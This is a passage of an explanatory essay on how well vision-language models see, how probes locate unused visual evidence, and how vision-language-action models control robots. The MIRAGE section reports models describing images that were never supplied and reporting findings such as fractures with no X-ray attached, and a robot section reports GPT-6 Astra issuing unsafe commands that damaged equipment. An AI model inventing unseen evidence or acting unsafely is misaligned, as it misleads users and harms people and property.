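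However, a model that differs from sighted people isn't always worse. Sighted people in industrialized societies tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts rely more on behavior and habitat. A text-only model that groups birds by diet and nesting may be closer to an ornithologist than to an ordinary sighted person.

Unlike text-only models, though, blind people also learn through touch, hearing and movement. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that people can learn size and shape by touch as well as by sight. Color allows the closest comparison, since blind people and text-only models both have to learn about it from language. Both do well on how colors relate to each other but, judging by Kim's study and the Kosmos-1 color tests, less well on the colors of particular things. Pictures could plausibly help with the colors of things,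 but they can't show how heavy an elephant is to push.

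## How well vision-language models see

A model can learn the color of a robin's breast from photographs only if it uses what is in them. In 2024 and 2025, the leading models often failed to do so, even with pictures a small child could describe. Later models read a printed page as well as people do, but they can still miss that an object has turned around from one photograph to the next.

### Overlapping circles and children's puzzles

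In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models on seven simple tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, or naming a circled letter. The models got 58% right on average. They struggled most when shapes touched or nearly touched, and the trouble persisted at every image resolution and line width tested.

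*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 388 questions based on child development tests and textbooks for children under 12. The questions use as little language as possible and ask a model to find the odd one out, follow a line through a tangle or count the blocks in a stack. Adults got 94.1% right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, got 49.7%, about 20 points below six-year-olds in a pilot comparison. The same model scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% on BabyVision and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, and no model counted more than 20.5% of the block stacks correctly.

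By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.5% on BabyVision and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, according to *Kimi K3*, which Moonshot AI published with its own model. Both could run Python code during the test, and the earlier models apparently could not, so better vision may explain only part of the rise.

### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

In September, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five rivals on 55 benchmarks. Astra was the best of the six at nearly everything. These are some of its scores beside those of people:

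| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Recognizing what is in a picture | 77.0 | 98.9 |
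| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscope images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks that current models still do poorly on, so the gaps between human and model scores are probably wider than they would be on everyday pictures. The human scores come from whichever people each benchmark's creators tested.

Counting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on that test but only 27.5% on the counting questions that Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) compiled in November for *HumanSightBench*. A typical item shows three egg trays and asks how many eggs they can hold. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people, working separately, all answered it correctly, and then removed those that models found easy. Astra had the best overall score, but it was only 65.6% even when a question counted as solved if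 any of three attempts was right. Because the test leaves out questions that models found easy, its scores don't measure how often models fail in general, but they do show that models still fail on some things people find easy.

Vision-language models can struggle to count objects in crowded scenes. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 counted the dots exactly in 58% to 80% of pictures, depending on the set-up. On FSC-147, a collection of photographs full of similar objects, it gave the exact number for 21% to 25% of the photographs and was off by five to eight objects on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly in at least 96% of a smaller set of dot pictures.

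Models also have trouble fitting several views into one space. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests this with sets of four views that contain a contradiction. People got 83.3% right and GPT-6 Astra Pro got 39.7%. Astra got 92% when the contradiction came from swapped objects, 27% when an object had moved and 7% when an object had rotated. No model got above 10% on rotation, while people got 76%. Astra's score of 89.6 on the broader tests of 3D reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee this skill.

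VSI-Bench consists of questions about videos of indoor spaces. *Space-X* (2026) reports scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast model a generation behind Google's best, both alone and as part of a system of software agents. The human scores come from Wizwand's *Multi-view global spatial scene understanding on VSI-Bench Tiny* and cover a smaller version of the test, so the comparison between humans and the model is approximate.

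| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | With Space-X | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 45.9 | 49.5 | 94.3 |
| Distance in meters | 30.4 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| Size of an object | 73.4 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| Size of a room | 50.6 | 55.3 | 45.9 |
| Which object is nearer | 59.6 | 71.4 | 94.7 |
| Direction | 52.7 | 67.2 | 95.8 |
| Planning a route | 53.1 | 87.5 | 95.8 |
| Order of appearance | 59.2 | 87.3 | 100 |
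| Overall | 53.1 | 66.4 | 79.2 |

The model estimates the sizes of objects and rooms better than people do. This may not come from vision, because a model can learn typical sizes, such as the height of a refrigerator, from text. It does much worse than people on questions whose answers depend on the particular room it is shown.

The leading models have caught up with people on interactive puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organization ARC Prize, players enter unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

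Part of that rise comes from memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games also require less visual skill than photographs do, since their worlds are grids of colored cells that can be written as numbers. Accepting images doesn't guarantee success either, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash accepts them but scored under 6%.

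The best models are roughly level on older computer vision tasks, such as outlining every gland in a tissue sample. In *MarrBench* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each averaged 60.2, with overlapping margins of error. When shown a circuit board with two defects, Gemini marked both, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder bridge but missed a thin trace.

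### One wrong answer about a traffic light

A wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a photograph with a red traffic light and, when asked what color the light is, answers "green".

If a photograph is 1,024 pixels wide and a red lamp in it is 16 pixels across, the lamp fills at most a quarter of one 32-pixel patch. An optional low-detail setting that halves the picture's width and height would shrink the lamp to 8 pixels across. The encoder may then produce vectors with no usable information about the lamp's color.

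When a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, the image vectors may encode the red, but the language model may not use them when it chooses its answer. The model may also be guessing from patterns in its training captions. If most of the traffic lights in those captions were green, "green" is a decent guess even without the image.

Researchers can separate these explanations by testing the vectors directly, and by removing or altering the picture to see whether the answer changes.

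### When the encoder loses the detail

MMVP, a 2024 benchmark, tests models on pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP encodes as nearly identical vectors. Many late-fusion models use CLIP as their encoder, and a language model that receives only CLIP's vectors has little chance of recovering the difference. Chen and colleagues note that models did badly on these pairs.

Extra detail can also make a picture harder for a model to read. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with words or objects hidden in a larger pattern, the kind that people make out by squinting. All the models failed, even with follow-up hints. After the researchers shrank the pictures, the models got nearly all of them right, and one model's accuracy rose from zero to more than 96%. The likely reason is that the full-size pictures produced many vectors about texture, which drew attention away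 from the hidden shape.

### When the detail goes unused

*Hidden in plain sight* (2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders. According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), answers read directly from the encoder's vectors were better than the complete model's on tasks that depend mainly on vision, so the bottleneck seemed to be how the language model used the vectors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had also found that the vectors contained enough information to solve their tasks with circles and lines.

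Reading an answer from vectors takes a probe, a small program that researchers train for the purpose. The one that Veikherman and colleagues built works like this on the traffic light. At each layer, they take the vector of an image patch and apply the step that normally turns the model's last vector into a score for every word. This ranks the whole vocabulary. Suppose that, for a patch on the lamp, "yellow" ranks 25th, "red" 40th, "green" 900th, "blue" 1,500th and "white" 3,000th. The patch's score for red is the share of rival colors that rank below it:

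s = (rivals ranked below "red") / (all rivals) = 3/4

A simple classifier combines the scores from all the layers to predict whether the vectors support "red". A second probe checks that the vectors show a traffic light. In these models the image comes before the question in the sequence, so the patch vectors can't depend on the question, and any evidence of red must have come from the image.

One study, using about 6,000 photographs and questions about color, material and shape, estimated that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

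A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated a lower limit on the share of errors in which the encoder captured the evidence but the model didn't use it. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20 of 100 pictures that the model got wrong. The researchers then blur or cover the object in all 100, and the probe finds nothing in 80. If the probe finds nothing at least 80% of the time when evidence really is missing, its original 20 misses can come from at most 20/0.8 = 25 pictures without evidence, so the other 75 or more had it. By this method, at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's had unused evidence, so the encoder can account for at most 22.5% and 39.0%.

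Raising the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe was detecting something real.

These models are small, and an object's color is easy to store, but the pattern also holds for a subtler property. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), researchers asked models how steeply a textured surface slants. The models did badly, but a linear formula applied to the vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted the slant as it appears from the camera with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. However, researchers train a probe like this on the exact question they want answered, which gives it an advantage over the model. *Seen but Unsaid* also cites work showing that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the picture unless researchers also test the model without the picture.

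Some errors that look like failures of vision are failures of reasoning. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had models copy out a diagram as well as answer a question about it. In 68% of the wrong answers, the copy was perfect. One version of Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors and copied the diagram perfectly in 115 of them. It also got the other 29 problems wrong when it received them as text, so none of its errors could be attributed to misreading the diagram.

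### When the model doesn't need the picture

Many questions about pictures are easy to answer without them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which models scored 42.9% on MMMU with no images at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested newer models in the same way, and found that they would describe an image that nobody had supplied and then reason from the description. It defines a score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

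In every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding images. The mirage score is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, so every score was above one half. For example, a model that gets 50% without images and 80% with them gains 30 points and has a mirage score of 50/80, or about 0.63. Some of the accuracy without images is luck, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

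*MIRAGE* suggests that a benchmark score can mostly measure knowledge, which would make vision-language models seem to see better than they do. Su and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both screened their questions to limit this, so the models' lower scores on those questions are better evidence of how well they see.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a reason why training allows the habit. Ordinary training data never contain a missing or mismatched picture, so a model that ignores pictures can do almost as well in training as one that uses them. Without a picture, the model in effect averages over the pictures it would expect:

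p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | picture, question) × p(picture | question)

Those expectations favor noteworthy findings, because people mostly ask about a picture when it shows something worth asking about. Someone who asks where the fracture is has usually seen one, so such a model is likely to report a fracture even when no X-ray is attached. In tests across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. This pooled figure overstates what any single model can do. Adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 point in one area and 77 in another.

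Altering the picture is a stricter test than removing it. In a classic illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and a model that knows the illusion from books can answer "equal" without comparing them. Redrawing one line so that it really is longer changes the right answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) made such changes and found that many models kept giving the same response.

### What has helped

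Tools have produced the largest measured gains. With Python, a model can crop and enlarge part of an image, measure distances in pixels or count regions of one color. Moonshot AI tested its own model and four rivals with and without Python on benchmarks including ZeroBench and CharXiv. ZeroBench contains very hard visual questions, and a model gets credit for a question if any of five attempts succeeds. CharXiv contains questions about charts in scientific papers.

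| Model | ZeroBench | ZeroBench with Python | CharXiv | CharXiv with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% | 84.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

Access to Python roughly doubled every score on ZeroBench, though some of that gain may come from doing arithmetic in code rather than from better vision. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, Python added only 1.6 to 5.3 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on knowledge.

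The Space-X system picks out the relevant parts of a video, keeps a record of the objects and events in them, and reasons from that record. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 34 points on route planning and 28 points on the order in which things appear, but by less than 4 points on counting and not at all on object size. A better record helps the model work out what happened when, but it can't include objects the model never noticed.

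Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their puzzles so that image and video generators could answer by drawing on the picture, as people usually do when they solve a maze on paper. The generators made promising gains on following lines and spotting small differences, two weak points of models that answer in words, but they were still unreliable overall.

Higher-resolution images are less certain to help. Resolution made little difference in the 2024 tests with circles and lines, and models needed a coarser view to recognize the hidden pictures.

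Models have also improved when working without tools. On Chartography, a chart-reading test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 44.8% for Fable 5.1 and 73.4% for Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% and Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%. Anthropic gives no human score.

### Poor eyesight or a mind built on words?

Optimists see these flaws as ordinary engineering problems that scale and better training are removing. Their best argument is the speed of improvement. By July, models could solve most of the puzzles that every model had failed in January, and they have reached human level at skills such as reading text and judging positions in a flat picture. If the encoder already captures the visual information needed, as the probes suggest, developers need to train the language model to use it, not invent a new kind of vision.

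More of the same training may not be enough to make models look at the picture instead of guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that extra data of the usual kind can't separate the two, because a model that guesses fits the data almost as well as one that looks. It proposes changing what the training rewards, which is still an engineering fix but not one that scale alone would provide. The argument is weaker in subjects where the picture adds 77 points, since a model that ignored the picture there would do badly in training.

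The other reading is that language still organizes these models, and that pictures help them only to the extent that they can be turned into something like words. The pattern of failures fits this well. GPT-6 Astra Pro finds most swapped objects, which are easy to describe, but almost no rotated ones, which are harder to describe. Rasheed and colleagues see a similar divide across their benchmarks, with models better at interpreting a scene than at measuring it. Even the best model's 3D reconstructions had about 2.3 times the error of a specialist program's. *Seen but Unsaid* also cites a 2026 finding that models judge whether two things look the same by relying on their names.

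ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra also supports this reading, but in that case the reliance on symbols looks like a strength. While playing, Astra wrote compressed notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" and planned its moves from them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished that level. A model that turns a scene into symbols can evidently reason about it very well, provided the symbols are accurate. They are accurate in a game made of colored cells, but describing a photograph this way requires measuring things like the angle of a chair, which is the kind of task these models do worst.

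The two readings are partly compatible. Developers could keep improving the measurements, by training or by having a program do them, without changing the part of the model that reasons. Vision would then widen the range of problems a model can take on but do less to improve its reasoning, much as Wu and colleagues found when they replaced training images with blanks. The strongest evidence against the language reading would be a large gain on rotation by a model that answers without writing code or first describing the scene in words. Such a gain would also matter in practice, because writing a program to measure an angle works for a floor plan but is much too slow for catching a falling cup.

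## Touch, force and movement in robots

With robots, researchers can measure fairly directly what a vision-language model contributes to a physical task. They can change the model that controls an arm, or add a force sensor to the arm's wrist, and count how often it gets a plug into a socket. Most of these experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces commands for the robot's arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on web data. They then train it on demonstrations, most of which people record by steering a robot remotely.

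RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, outputs movements as tokens, just as it outputs words. Suppose the robot's hand can move up to 10 cm left or right in one step, and developers divide that range into 256 equal intervals, numbered from 0. A move of 3 cm to the right falls in interval 166, so the model learns to output the token for 166. When someone asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 chose a rock. In unfamiliar scenarios it succeeded in 62% of trials, against 32% for RT-1, a Google model that was not built on a vision-language model. RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so its web training data may not explain the whole difference.

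Many newer systems add a separate network, the action head, that outputs movements as plain numbers. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains its action head much as Tong and colleagues train a model to generate images, with a recorded movement in place of the picture. The network receives a blend of movement and noise and must output the movement minus the noise. If the demonstrator moved the hand 2 cm and the noise is −1 cm, a blend of one quarter movement and three quarters noise is −0.25 cm, and the correct output is 3 cm. To act, the system starts from noise and takes four steps, each adding a quarter of the network's output. In this example, it goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2 cm. It does this for 16 successive commands at once. The robot carries out eight of them before the system takes new pictures and plans again.

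### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar movements

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a "progress score" for its 2025 model under several kinds of novelty. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the task needed new movements. The categories may not be equally hard, but one would expect this order if the model had learned from web data what things look like and what people call them, and much less about how to move.

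Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can follow commands for tasks absent from its training data. It folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model combines Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters, with an action network of 860 million. More than four fifths of its parameters come from a model that Google trained for other purposes. An earlier version, π0.5, was meant to work in unfamiliar homes, though Physical Intelligence called it "far from perfect". In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that controls whole humanoid robots and a smaller one that adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

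Companies choose their own demonstrations, so a shared test is more informative. One such test, RoboDojo, has 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the best of 40 publicly listed robot models succeeded 19.3% of the time, and π0.5 6.9%.

### A chatbot at the controls

The same team then gave the controls to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The team did not train it on any robot data, though its original training may have included some. Astra received camera images and the arms' positions, and replied with the position each hand should move to. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 robot-trained models. GPT-5.5, with the same controls, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts.

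Astra's average hides an extreme split:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, but the robot-trained models did not, so the ranking is slightly unfair to them. That difference can't explain so large a split. Across the precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, and one robot-trained model reached 20%.

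Other teams found similar results. In *VICTR* (2026), Astra always identified the right objects and what each was for, but its physical execution limited its performance. Zhou, Hou and colleagues measured a 40% success rate on real robots in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests because Astra kept issuing unsafe movement commands, some of which damaged equipment.

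GPT-6 Astra is very slow at controlling robots. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a 30-second run by a simulated humanoid that took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The calls took nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to pause the physics while it waited.

### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot?

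The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra suggests that it does, but those two models differ in many undisclosed ways. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *VLM4VLA*. They added the same action network (under 1% new parameters) to nine openly available vision-language models and gave them identical robot training for three simulated benchmarks.

Starting from a pretrained model greatly improved performance. On SimplerEnv, a set of pick-up and stacking tasks, one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the same network trained on the robot data from scratch.

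The choice of pretrained model had a much less predictable effect. Across the nine models, scores on ordinary vision-language tests had a correlation of 0.84 with robot performance on the Calvin benchmark, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, was the best on SimplerEnv and within a point of the best on LIBERO. With nine models, the two negative correlations could easily be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that general test scores were poor predictors of robot skill on those two benchmarks.

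None of the nine was close to the size of a leading commercial model. Yu and colleagues extended the range to 552 billion parameters with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. They froze each vision-language model and trained only the action head, using the same demonstrations every time. These are success rates, with a range where they tested two models of the same size:

| Simulated test | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion | 552 billion |
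|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 90.7–91.2% | 93.6–94.0% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO with changed objects or scenes | 23.3–29.3% | 22.8–30.1% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar kitchens | 42.8–45.2% | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| Two-handed tasks, objects varied | 31.9–37.1% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| LIBERO goals, five demonstrations per task | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% |

Gains from size are inconsistent up to 32 billion parameters, which agrees with VLM4VLA. The largest model is clearly ahead, especially when the scene has changed or demonstrations are scarce. With 50 demonstrations per task, its lead over the 32-billion model on the LIBERO goals disappeared (95.4% against 95.2%). But size is not the only difference, because the DeepSeek model also has a different design and developer and received more than twice as many tokens per observation.

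Yu and colleagues then had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with a 2-billion-parameter model and 9 of 10 with the largest model. It succeeded in 8 of 10 with the vision-language part of π0.5, a small model that had already trained on a lot of robot data. Ten trials are too few to distinguish 8 successes from 9, so training on robot data and using a larger model may be two ways to get the same result.

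The kind of extra training seems to matter more than the amount. In VLM4VLA, extra training on spatial questions improved Qwen2.5-VL's answers to such questions by about 15% but slightly lowered its robot score. Training another model, especially its image encoder, to predict recorded arm movements raised its SimplerEnv score from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder stayed frozen afterwards. The encoder had apparently been keeping the information needed to answer questions about an image and losing some of the information needed to control an arm. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) likewise reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points from continuing a vision-language model's pre-training for physical tasks and changing nothing else.

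Training on robot data can also harm a model. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), a vision-language model trained only on robot data lost all ability to produce language. Mixing ordinary image-and-text data into the training prevented this and improved most of its scores. In the real-robot tests reported in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), only one of three vision-language models could fold a shirt, and larger models were not consistently better.

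### What a camera cannot read

Some quantities that matter to a hand never appear in an image. To hold a bottle between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force N large enough that friction supports the weight:

2μN ≥ mg

Here m is the mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip. A half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If condensation lowers μ to 0.2, the minimum rises to about 12.3 newtons. The dry and wet bottles may look almost the same, and a photograph does not show m, μ or N.

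Video can reveal some of this when things move. A sliding box slows down at a rate of μg, so if video shows it slowing at 2 m/s², the friction coefficient μ is about 0.2. Mass cancels out of that calculation, so a heavy box and a light one slide alike, just as they fall alike. A collision can reveal mass. If a 1 kg ball loses 2 m/s by hitting another ball, which gains 0.5 m/s, the second ball has a mass of 4 kg. If neither mass is known, the video gives only their ratio.

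A picture shows contact force only if something visibly bends. A sponge with a stiffness of 500 newtons per meter shrinks by 1 cm under 5 newtons, so someone who knows the sponge can read the force from its shape. Some touch sensors work this way, using a tiny camera to watch a soft pad. A hard plastic plug might be 200 times as stiff, so 5 newtons would compress it by only 0.05 mm. The plug also hides the socket from the camera at the moment of contact.

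A robot can also use its own position as a clue. If the controller commands 10 mm of movement and the arm travels only 2 mm, something is in the way. Text-only models have probably learned all of these formulas, but they still need measurements of the particular bottle to apply them.

### Adding touch and force

The largest experiment on this comes from Stanford. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to π0.5 in almost 2,500 trials on a real arm. The first changed only the training, giving the action network about six times as many examples in which the movement is nearly free of noise. These examples teach tiny corrections, and standard training includes few of them. The second added a force sensor on the wrist and fed its readings into the action network.

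| Task | Original π0.5 | New training | New training and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug into a socket | 30% | 50% | 57.5% |
| USB connector into a port | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Press a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Insert a key to the right depth | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Wipe a board | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 66% |

Of the 27 points gained, 17 came without any new sense, so not every failure with a plug should be blamed on missing touch. For the key, however, the team used keys that looked identical but had different lengths, so no camera could show when to stop. Force sensing added 22.5 points there.

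They also checked that the model was using the readings by training and testing a version with random noise in their place. Success fell from 60% to 5% with the key and from 75% to 17.5% with the button. Both scores with noise are well below those of the version with no force input, so the noise itself must have done harm, and these drops overstate the value of force. The drop on the plug was small enough to be chance.

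The original π0.5 wiped the board every time without force sensing, largely because the arm's springy controller kept the eraser against the surface. In *A2I-VLA* (2026), π0.5 did worse at wiping because it couldn't sense whether it was pressing hard enough, and it left some of the writing behind. Across that paper's three tasks, a system with force and touch sensing succeeded in 95% of trials and π0.5 in 70%. Whether a robot needs to feel a surface can therefore depend on how its motors respond to being pushed.

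Adding a force or touch sensor helps little if the model doesn't learn to use its data. Two earlier methods for feeding force into a VLA scored 40.5% and 37.5% in the Stanford tests, about the same as π0.5 with no force data. One likely reason is that a force sensor reads close to zero for most of a demonstration, so the model learns to rely on the cameras. In *VTAM* (2026), a robot succeeded in 90% of trials on a task with a chip and 95% on wiping. Both rates fell to 10% when the researchers removed a training objective that kept the model attending to contact, even though the model still received the touch data. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch readings to a camera-based system raised success on four tasks from 58.75% to 68.75%, and better ways of combining the two raised it to 95%.

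Touch can help a robot learn actions as well as carry them out. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) left touch out while the system learned a compact code for its actions. Success fell by 30 points on peeling and 27 on cutting, although the robot still had its touch sensors when it worked. In *FAVLA* (2026), a camera-only system succeeded 63.3% and 50% of the time on two tasks. Frequent force readings raised success and cut the peak force on one of the tasks from 12.8 to 10.1 newtons. Success rates don't capture that reduction in force, which matters when handling fragile objects.

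Robots can sometimes estimate force without measuring it. The system in *FD-VLA* (2026) learns to do this from real force readings during training, and it performed better with its estimate than with the raw sensor signal, which is noisy. This should work where the robot can infer the force from the situation, as when a gripper visibly stops against a shelf, but it could not work for the look-alike keys.

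Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated touch tasks, with 100 trials for each kind of input:

| What Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch data alone | 16% |
| Camera and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera and forces written out as numbers | 50% |
| Camera, touch pictures and numbers | 48% |

Force readings helped most when given as text. Astra could detect a jump in a reading, infer that the plug had hit the rim, back off and try again, though half the trials still failed. A general model has evidently learned a good deal about what forces mean, presumably from text, and lacked only the measurements.

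### Do video models get the physics right?

A model that could predict from video what will happen when a hand pushes a cup would need far fewer robot demonstrations. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled, fell and collided. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos but went wrong outside it, even in larger models. The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training example, with color affecting the match more than speed.

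In January 2025 Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described a test in which they filmed real events, such as toppling dominoes, and gave the opening seconds to several commercial and research video generators. The continuations often differed from what really happened, and the generators that produced the most lifelike clips were not the most accurate. Those systems are older than Veo 3, so the scores are out of date, but a convincing video is probably still poor evidence of correct physics.

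Tong and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained a model to predict the next view of a scene from the current view and a movement described in text. Its ability to do this came mainly from general training on data such as ordinary video, and it needed few recordings made for the purpose. However, predicting how a room looks from one step further on depends on geometry, not on weight or friction.

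For robot control, a model that generates pictures seems about as good a starting point as one that describes them. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares similar systems built on each, both also trained to predict what would happen next. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated two-armed benchmark, the system built on the image generator FLUX.2 scored 93.1%, about 3 points more than the one built on a small Qwen vision-language model. The Qwen system scored higher on LIBERO-Plus, which varies lighting, camera angle and layout.

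### How little robot data there is

DROID, one of the best-known public collections of robot demonstrations, took a year to gather and holds about 350 hours. The company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours. LeCun estimates that reading the text used to train a language model would take 170,000 years at eight hours a day. That is about 500 million hours, or roughly 1,800 times the larger collection. An hour of reading and an hour of robot demonstration are not really comparable, but the gap is huge.

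Each robot demonstration is also less useful than it might be because it is specific to one arm and gripper. Videos of people using their hands are much more plentiful, and Physical Intelligence has studied how robot models become able to learn from them as the models grow. But these videos don't record how hard anyone pressed, so collecting more of them would help more with reaching and sequencing than with insertion.

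Better vision-language models also reduce the need for robot data. On the LIBERO goals, Yu and colleagues' largest model did slightly better after 10 demonstrations per task than the 2-billion-parameter model did after 50 (87.8% against 85.6%).

### Where the remaining failures lie

One reading of the evidence is that vision and language supplied most of the generality robots now have. Without pretraining on images and text, success on SimplerEnv falls by about two thirds or more, and a model not specifically prepared for the job beat 40 that had trained on robots. On this view, the remaining problems are a matter of scale and engineering, like the training schedule that gave the Stanford team 17 points.

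The other reading is based on where the failures happen. In the charger trials with familiar layouts, all three systems could grasp the charger and pass it across, and every failure came at the insertion. Astra interprets the instruction correctly but knocks over the tower. These failures happen at contact, where web data help least, and nobody has touch data on anywhere near the scale of the web.

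I think the first reading is right about how robots came to handle new objects and instructions, and the second is right that better vision won't solve a core of tasks. It is unclear how large that core is. The largest vision-language model took 58 seconds to align and insert the charger and the smallest took 86, so imprecise vision caused some of the difficulty that seems to come from a lack of touch.

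Neither interpretation gives much evidence about the value of images compared with text, because these experiments test the two together. They compare vision-language models, which were pretrained on both, with networks trained from scratch, which were pretrained on neither. None of these studies started with a text-only model, added an image encoder trained only on robot footage, and measured how much pretraining on text alone helped the model control the arm.

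## How definitions of AGI change the forecast

GPT-6 Astra usually identifies the object a task calls for, but in the RoboDojo tests it never got the tubes into their rack. That failure keeps a system from being AGI only if AGI requires physical skill, and published definitions differ on whether it does. They also differ on whether it requires sight. Because forecasters mean different things by AGI, some of the spread in their predicted dates comes from their definitions, though less than one might expect.

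### Leaving out the body

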